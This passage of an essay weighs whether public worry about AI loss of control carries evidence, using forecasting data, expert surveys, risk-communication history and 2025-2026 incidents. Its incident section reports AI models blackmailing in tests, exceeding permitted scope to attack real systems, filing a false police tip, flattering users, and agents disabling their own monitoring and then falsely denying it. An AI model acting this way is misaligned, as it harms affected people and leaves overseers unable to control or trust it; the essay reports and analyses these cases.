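People who believe in the danger reply that human motives aren't necessary. A system that has to finish a long task will usually fail if someone switches it off halfway, so a capable planner could have a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever the task. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the system plans about its own shutdown and that training hasn't taught it to accept one. In some of the incidents that Anthropic studied, models tried to stop the task themselves.

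Another reply is that projecting human motives onto machines can help put them there, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of fiction about hostile machines. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced its models' blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. If Anthropic is right about the cause, its models picked up human ideas about machines, so it isn't foolish to look for human-like motives in them. It would also mean that developers can find and remove some of those motives. But Anthropic's more recent case studies still include models that acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

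According to the common-sense argument, an AI system would be hard to control if it were more capable than people in the relevant ways and had aims that conflicted with theirs. This is enough to refute the assumption that makers can always control what they make. It doesn't establish whether a system will have such aims, which is the question specialists disagree about most. The argument also carries the same weight however many people rely on it.

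### Faults that users noticed first

Lay people have direct evidence about how released AI systems behave, and ordinary users have sometimes noticed things that developers missed. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it became excessively flattering. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an overly flattering update got through the company's checks. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on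 Monday it began restoring the old version.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model's flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. Users therefore probably helped cause the fault that other users complained about. A person who receives one compliment may well give it a thumbs-up, but the pattern is easier to see when thousands of people compare the compliments they received.

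One of OpenAI's models flattered users, which its models were not supposed to do under the company's written rules. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) found it worrying that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The case gives lay people a modest example of an AI system doing what its makers did not intend. But the flattery came from the way OpenAI had combined its training signals, and the company reversed it within days, so the case is weak evidence about whether a more dangerous aim would be as easy to find and remove.

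Users of Anthropic's Claude models had a similar success that summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that in August and early September they began to complain of worse or inconsistent answers. At first this looked like normal variation, but Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults.

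Some users had gone further and accused Anthropic of making the models worse to save money. Anthropic denied this, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand (quoted in Willison 2025). If that is true, the users were right that the models had got worse but wrong about the motive, much as the Cumbrian farmers were right about their sheep but at most half right about Sellafield.

It happened again in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms, depending on when and how they used the tool. The problems had three causes. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March it made a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session left idle for an hour, but that cleared it at every step,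 so the tool seemed forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which made the tool worse at programming.

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic acknowledges that neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. The fault that made the tool forgetful had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of testing. The company said it could find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

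These reports meet most of the conditions on the checklist for lay claims. People used the systems every day, saw the results quickly, and had little reason to invent a problem. They could also post an example for others to try. Public worry about loss of control rarely has any of these advantages. People can also report only the behavior they see. A system that was hiding its actions from its makers would probably hide them from users too, and its answers might still be excellent.

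### What the incidents of 2026 confirm

Specialists rather than ordinary users discovered the most serious incidents disclosed in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that the test environment was not connected to the internet, but it was, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

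A related incident occurred when the British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the same models. The institute had connected its tests to the internet on purpose, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

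Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, then described less serious cases in which models worked around access restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police in Philadelphia took one case more seriously, in which a model told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages had submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing.

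By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). A few days later, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) described two cases of agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

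By the end of October, the incidents should have convinced anyone that AI systems don't only do what their makers intend. They are weaker evidence that AI systems have the kind of aims people fear from films. In the four incidents it examined in September, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models pressed on with the task and read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic edited the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring are more troubling, though OpenAI thought excessive persistence might explain their behaviour too.

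The incidents also showed that a system can do harm before its makers decide to release it. A cautious release policy, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether companies will "deploy it anyway", would not have prevented these incidents.

The evidence on institutions is mixed. The public's suspicion that AI companies don't fully understand their products was well founded, but the suspicion that they would hide every failure was not. Anthropic's checks before release did not show that its models could behave this badly. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it admitted that it should not have relied so much on what they wrote. But it also searched its own records, published what it found, paused some work and gave METR wide access to investigate.

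None of the incidents was irreversible, and none was a full loss of control, because the makers could still stop and correct their systems.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published that autumn, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human wishes was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders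 could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

This makes the claim about capabilities more important than it looks in the table. A lay person can follow the reasoning that a system that is safe mainly because it can't do much will become less safe as it improves, unless its safeguards improve too. Working out how close a system is to becoming dangerous takes tests and access that lay people don't have and specialists have only in part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI research, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

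## How public and expert judgements of AI compare

Specialists can test AI systems that most people never see, so we would expect them to forecast AI better than the public. Researchers have begun to check this using questions whose answers are now known.

### Accuracy so far

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

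By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that would have beaten only about 3% of the participants. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

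The public's score appears to describe individual members of the public. The institute compares the public with "individual forecasters" and reports pooled forecasts only for the tournament's participants. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. If pooling helped the public equally, its median forecast would be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant's, at roughly the 21st percentile instead of the third. It would still be 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the participants' pooled forecast.

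Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the test rewarded people who expected the near future to resemble the recent past. Someone could do very well on it and still fail to foresee a loss of control, which would be a sharp break with the past.

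On AI, experts and superforecasters both expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
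| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast of 25% isn't necessarily mistaken if the event happens, since such events should happen one time in four. But both groups gave all four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The four results are not independent, because the same burst of progress in language models produced them all. They are good evidence that both groups underestimated that progress, but they don't show much about how well either group would forecast other things.

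The two groups also disagreed about extinction. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause it by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts did better on AI progress, but that is weak support for their higher number. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk, it found correlations close to zero.

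That result doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, and these scores mixed AI with matters such as the price of hydrogen. For now, though, a good record on short-run questions doesn't give anyone much extra authority on extinction. By the same reasoning, the public's poor record, though a good reason to ignore its views on hydrogen prices, is a weaker reason to ignore its worry about AI.

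### How the pooled public did on ForecastBench

The public looks much better on ForecastBench, a test that the same institute runs to compare AI systems with people. A typical question is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month or whether a country will have more riots than usual. Karger, Bastani and colleagues first compared the public, superforecasters and AI models on 200 questions.

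ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The organisers also adjust the scores for question difficulty.

In 2024 the median public forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. AI models had overtaken it, while the public benchmark itself was the same as before. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI systems level with the superforecasters, so the public has almost certainly fallen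 below 22nd by now.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The company has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

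The public's second place on ForecastBench is consistent with its poor score in the tournament, because ForecastBench ranked a pooled public forecast and the tournament apparently scored individuals. The public's competitors on ForecastBench in 2024 were also mostly AI models much weaker than today's, and they included no group of subject experts. The result shows that a crowd of non-specialists can forecast ordinary events quite well, but not that it matches specialists on AI.

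An accurate forecast can also add nothing to what we already know. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had largely copied the prediction-market prices in its instructions, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and those prices. Anyone who could already see the prices would have learned almost nothing from the model, just as public worry adds nothing for someone who knows the expert warnings that caused it.

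### How fast people expect AI to improve

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff.

The public group had about 1,400 members at the start. The Forecasting Research Institute describes most of them as "especially engaged participants in previous research", and weighted their answers to match the American population. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few young people, but not for the ways unusually engaged volunteers think differently from people who never answer surveys.

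In the first three surveys, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. To check whether low effort or poor understanding could explain this, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who had been inaccurate. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

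The gap remained in 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the results of a survey published in February. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers April and May, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers May and June.

| Median forecast or share of respondents | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
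| AI beats the superforecasters' mark on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Some of these forecasts already look too cautious. In the spring survey, the public's median forecast was that AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

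Experts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress on other questions. In *Wave 2* (2025), the institute asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. The median answer was 60% by 2040, and a quarter of the experts said less than 30%. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

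The public has also changed its mind less than experts and superforecasters have. The institute asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. We would expect this if most people don't follow technical progress closely, although people can also have good reasons for not reacting to every new model.

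The most recent survey, in June and July 2026, was about AI's benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progressed slowly, but 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. The public also expected rapid progress to reduce deaths, but by less.

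### Why people who expect less from AI like it less

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do, yet is more negative about AI. This seems odd, because slower progress should give people less to fear.

The public and experts differ mostly over AI's benefits. In paired surveys in 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The two groups were sometimes much closer on particular dangers. Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that both were highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, though the public worried more than experts about job losses.

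*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, found that only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public saw no positive impact. Yet when both groups picked harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

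O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from 92 countries with the public in one country, and the official survey took place a year earlier, so the exact gaps between the two groups mean little. But another survey they cite, by Bao and colleagues, also found that many scientists see both risks and benefits in AI. About 41% of its AI scientists thought both were high, compared with 21% of the public.

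Typical experts and typical members of the public may see similarly serious risks from AI, but the experts may think these risks are worth taking while the public sees little reason to take them. Someone who expects AI mainly to replace their job and spread lies online has good reason to dislike it even if it never becomes much more intelligent. That worry is about who gains and loses from AI, so it is weak evidence about whether engineers could stop an AI system that resisted them.

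The forecasts of harm support this reading. The public gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050, about half the other groups' estimates. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so this is not a forecast of loss of control. Still, if the public disliked AI because it expected more disasters than experts do, its estimate should have been higher than theirs.

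Combining these forecasts with national polls requires care. Experts' answers about AI's effect on the country were nearly the same in Pew's survey (56% positive) and the institute's (57.5%), but the public's answers differed widely (17% and 42%). American opinion of AI did not improve that much between 2024 and 2026, and most polls suggest that it got worse. The institute's engaged volunteers are probably much fonder of AI than the people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned for human survival.

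If the pattern holds more widely, it weakens one version of the noise view, because people who believed everything AI companies say about their products would expect very fast progress, and the public doesn't. It also weakens the signal view. The usual argument for loss of control starts from AI becoming far more capable than people, so someone who doubts that this will happen soon probably isn't worried because of that argument.

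### Disagreement among experts

O'Donovan and colleagues published the newest large survey of AI researchers in March 2026, but the researchers answered it in June and July 2024, before the incidents and much of the progress described above. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

The 3% figure that O'Donovan and colleagues present as a correction to talk of extinction depends on how they sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Adding all of these to the 3% gives at most about 12%, and some of those answers had nothing to do with losing control.

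A person's greatest worry is also a poor guide to how likely they think a disaster is. In 2023 another survey asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of respondents in that series of surveys gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. Those results are compatible with the 3%. Similarly, many voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction from AI likely but didn't rank AI among their top political issues. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied their views are. The tournament results give that objection some support.

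Field surveyed 111 experts to find the reasons for the disagreement, and describes two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and tends to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expects it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

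The camps are less separate than they sound. Field found that certain beliefs tend to go together, which can happen without people falling into two groups, and many answers were near the middle of the scale. Of all the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

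The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them than those who think the idea is silly. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

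### Whom to count as an expert

Asking only safety researchers would make the danger from AI look large. Respondents to Field's survey rated their agreement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. But only ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

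People often choose to work on AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous. If 1,000 students' estimates of the danger vary widely for no good reason, and only the 50 most worried become safety researchers, a survey of those researchers will find great concern whether or not AI is dangerous. They may also have a career incentive to stay concerned, since fewer safety researchers would be needed if AI were safe.

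People who build AI may have the opposite bias, because of the salary and selection effects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Self-interest could explain this, or less worried people may be more likely to join firms. Either way, these researchers' lack of worry is weaker evidence of safety than the same view from people with no stake.

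Forecasts of progress show less sign of bias. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff in 408 pairings and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of the five leading AI companies, and a bias about whether AI is dangerous might not affect a forecast of the number of driverless taxis.

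Excluding everyone with a stake in the answer would remove most of the people who understand the systems, so it is more useful to ask each group about what it knows best. People inside AI companies know most about what unreleased models can do, and safety researchers have thought hardest about how control could fail. Superforecasters know less about both but also have less reason to prefer an answer. People provide better evidence when they speak against their own interest, or change their minds after entering a field, than when they say what their job would lead us to expect.

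### Insiders who want to slow down

In 2026 many insiders appeared to speak against their interests. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

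The employees' letter is better evidence of danger than the same letter from 1,100 safety campaigners would be, because many of the signatories would lose money if AI development slowed. But it is much weaker evidence than 1,100 independent opinions, because colleagues read the same internal reports and talk to each other, and many more employees didn't sign. The signatories also asked for the ability to control the pace of development, which someone could sensibly want even if they put the chance of disaster at 2%.

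The chief executives' motives are harder to judge. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but a rule that slows every company does it much less harm and may keep new competitors out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

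The plan fits that accusation only partly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, but the wait would slow the leading companies most, and Anthropic was one of them. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and METR estimated that Anthropic was itself speeding up.

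The calls for a slowdown are reasonable evidence that people with inside knowledge take the danger seriously. They should count for more than another poll of the public, particularly since they probably caused some of the worry the September polls recorded.

### What the public adds when experts are split

When experts disagree about AI risk, the public doesn't gain any new information, so public opinion doesn't become better evidence. It may look like a natural tiebreaker only because nothing else seems to settle the matter.

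Suppose someone trusts two camps equally. One camp puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and the other at 30%, so the person's own estimate is the average, 15.5%. Suppose also that widespread public worry is 1.5 times as likely if the second camp understands AI better. Learning that the public is worried raises the person's trust in that camp from 50% to 60%, and their estimate from 15.5% to 18.4%. A technical result five times as likely if the second camp was right would instead raise the estimate from 15.5% to about 25%.

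The 1.5 may be too high for someone who has followed the experts' dispute, since much of the public's worry comes from one side of it. The figure also rests on the assumption that the public agrees with the worried camp, which is only partly true. Most Americans share that camp's concern, but in the institute's surveys the public is closer to the sceptics on how fast AI will improve, so we can't simply count public opinion as a large vote for either side.

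Lay people can add more on the parts of the dispute that concern organisations. For example, Field's experts disagreed about the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". That is partly a claim about whether a company would shut down a profitable system on ambiguous evidence when a rival was close to catching up.

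## Telling the public about AI risk

What to tell people about AI depends partly on how much weight their worry deserves. If the worry is noise, as Hammer thinks, communicators should correct people or calm them down, but they should also listen if it carries information. The evidence partly supports both approaches, since public worry is weak evidence about loss of control, but lay people know useful things about released AI systems and the companies that make them.

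Risk researchers took about twenty years to learn that they have to find out what people believe before trying to correct those beliefs. This applies even to someone who is sure that public worry about AI is not evidence about the actual risk.

### Why supplying the facts was not enough

The deficit model is the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, and that the remedy is to provide that information. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) describes how companies and agencies that start with something like this view tend to try one strategy after another, each time hoping the latest will be enough.

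| Strategy | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | If the risk later becomes controversial, the experts' silence looks suspicious |
| Tell people the numbers | Few people can interpret raw risk estimates, and some distrust the source |
| Explain the numbers | Many people want to know how the process works, or need only a few of the facts |
| Show that people already accept similar risks | People accept risks for the benefits, so accepting one doesn't commit them to another |
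| Show that it is a good deal | The same trade-off can look good or bad depending on how someone describes it |
| Treat people nicely | Courtesy looks like manipulation if people can't influence the decision |
| Make people partners | Some conflicts are real, and better communication won't remove them |

Fischhoff admits that this history is speculative, since nobody had documented it systematically. He also doesn't think the later strategies replace the earlier ones, so a company that treats its neighbours as partners still has to get the numbers right.

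The deficit model works when people disagree with experts because of a factual mistake that the experts can correct. Parents who thought the MMR vaccine caused autism needed to know that it didn't. But the model fails when the experts are wrong, as they were about how long Cumbrian sheep would stay contaminated, or when people disagree about who should bear a risk.

The first strategy fails for loss of control of AI, because specialists disagree so widely that communicators have no agreed figure to give the public. Communicators can still supply many smaller facts, such as what happened in the incidents of 2026.

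### Mapping what people believe

Fischhoff and his colleagues developed the mental-models method to find out which facts people are missing. They first draw a diagram of what specialists know about how a hazard arises and what controls it. They then interview lay people, starting with open questions to avoid suggesting answers, and compare their beliefs with the diagram. Finally, they write a message that fills the gaps that matter, corrects mistakes and reinforces what people already have right.

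Radon shows why this is useful. Researchers found that some householders thought the gas would contaminate a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste might. In fact, radon decays within days, and ventilation can solve the problem. Householders who believed the damage was permanent had little reason to test, because they thought they could do nothing about a bad result. A leaflet that gave only the number of lung cancer deaths would have frightened them without correcting the mistake.

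For AI, the diagram could start from the five claims about capability, unintended aims, deployment, institutions and irreversibility. Interviewers might find that one person thinks an AI system has to hate people to be dangerous, while another assumes that someone can always switch it off. The first needs to hear how a system could resist shutdown just to finish a task. The second needs to hear what might stop people from using the switch, including commercial pressure. Telling them both the same probability of extinction would not address either misunderstanding.

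The method needs some adapting, because specialists agree on radon but not on AI. An accurate diagram would mark the links they dispute, and the communicator would have to explain the dispute instead of treating one side's view as correct.

People also don't need every fact. Fischhoff describes work by Jon Merz on an operation to clear an artery that supplies the brain. Merz calculated how learning about each side effect would change a rational patient's decision, and found that only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference. Doctors should hide nothing, but they should make sure patients understand those few.

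### Reassurance in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes began to shake the Italian city of L'Aquila in October 2008 and continued through the winter. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) tells the story of Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon who grew up there. When he was a child, his father took the family to a nearby square whenever the ground shook at night, and the children slept in the car. Other families did the same.

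Meanwhile a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting earthquakes from radon measurements. Scientists had never accepted the method, and he made at least two false forecasts. On 30 March 2009, according to Giuliani, civil-protection officials cited him for causing public alarm and banned him from making public statements. The next day a national commission on major risks met in L'Aquila for an hour. Enzo Boschi, one of the six scientists there, later said that "the point of the meeting was to calm the population" and that the scientists had not realised this at the time.

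Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told journalists that there was "no danger" and that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red. Two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy.

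After a strong tremor on the night of 5 April, Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to sleep outside. He persuaded the family to stay inside because of the official reassurances. A few hours later an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the city, including his wife and daughter.

Officials had a difficult choice. A study of other earthquake-prone parts of Italy had found that a medium-sized shock in such a series was followed by a major earthquake within days only about 2% of the time, so about 49 out of 50 evacuations would have been unnecessary. But officials could have said that a major earthquake was unlikely though far more likely than usual, that many old buildings could collapse, and that sleeping outside after a strong shock was a sensible precaution. People remember L'Aquila and the remark about the wine because the earthquake came, but "no danger" would have been a bad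 description of a 2% chance even if it hadn't.

Prosecutors argued that the reassurance had led at least 29 residents to stay indoors, as Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* recounts. Scientific American's *The L'Aquila Verdict* says poor communication failed a frightened community but did not directly cause the deaths. The courts eventually acquitted the six scientists and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

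The residents couldn't predict earthquakes any better than Giuliani could, but they had an easy precaution that worked without a prediction, and the officials talked some of them out of it.

### The fear of panic

Officials often play down a danger because they expect the public to panic, but disaster sociologists have found since the 1950s that panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, concluded that people in fires, floods and explosions rarely flee blindly. They usually look for their relatives and help strangers. In 2008 the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that officials who expect panic can do harm, for example by withholding information that people need to protect themselves.

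This research is mostly about visible emergencies that end within hours or days, so it is less informative about an abstract danger like loss of control. Alarm can also do damage without panic, as the MMR scare did. But anyone who wants to hide bad news about AI to prevent a panic should have some evidence that a panic is likely. The Argument's poll suggests the opposite problem, that many people who think extinction is likely don't treat it as a priority.

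### What experiments on AI messages show

It is much easier to find out whether a message changes people's answers than whether it improves them. An informal survey tried to measure some of both. It asked roughly 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. Ten arguments were about AI danger. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

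After reading, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The music argument was among the three worst at raising estimates, as it should have been, but it was also among the three that people rated most compelling. Some people may have meant only that it was a good argument about music. Other answers are harder to explain. For example, one person rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

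The argument from expert opinion did worst because it cited an expert estimate of around 5%, when the median respondent had started at 11%. Anyone who trusted the experts and had started above 5% should have lowered their estimate. A campaigner would count this as a failed message, although people may have understood it correctly.

Counterarguments also affected people's estimates. In a small first round, each argument came with objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the organisers removed the objections, estimates went up overall. The organisers describe the project as small and scrappy, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

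In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report a much larger shift at Harvard. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

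The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the middle answer moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

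The newcomers may have learned something important, or they may have been less able to spot the talk's weak points. The survey can't show which, because it covered a single event with no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of its two authors was the speaker. A better test would give similar audiences an equally polished talk by a sceptic. If newcomers moved just as far the other way, their shift at Harvard would be better evidence that talks sway newcomers than that AI is dangerous.

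Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. It compares two hypotheses about the audience: that people who changed their answers tended to move up, and that they were equally likely to move either way. Even a ratio this large is therefore not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Reading can change opinions as well. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The second change is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

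Another 718 people read neutral articles, some of which described AI systems as thinking and making decisions while others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to their views. This is slight evidence against the idea that people fear AI because writers describe it as human-like, although one sitting can't show the effect of years of such language.

### Jobs and children or extinction

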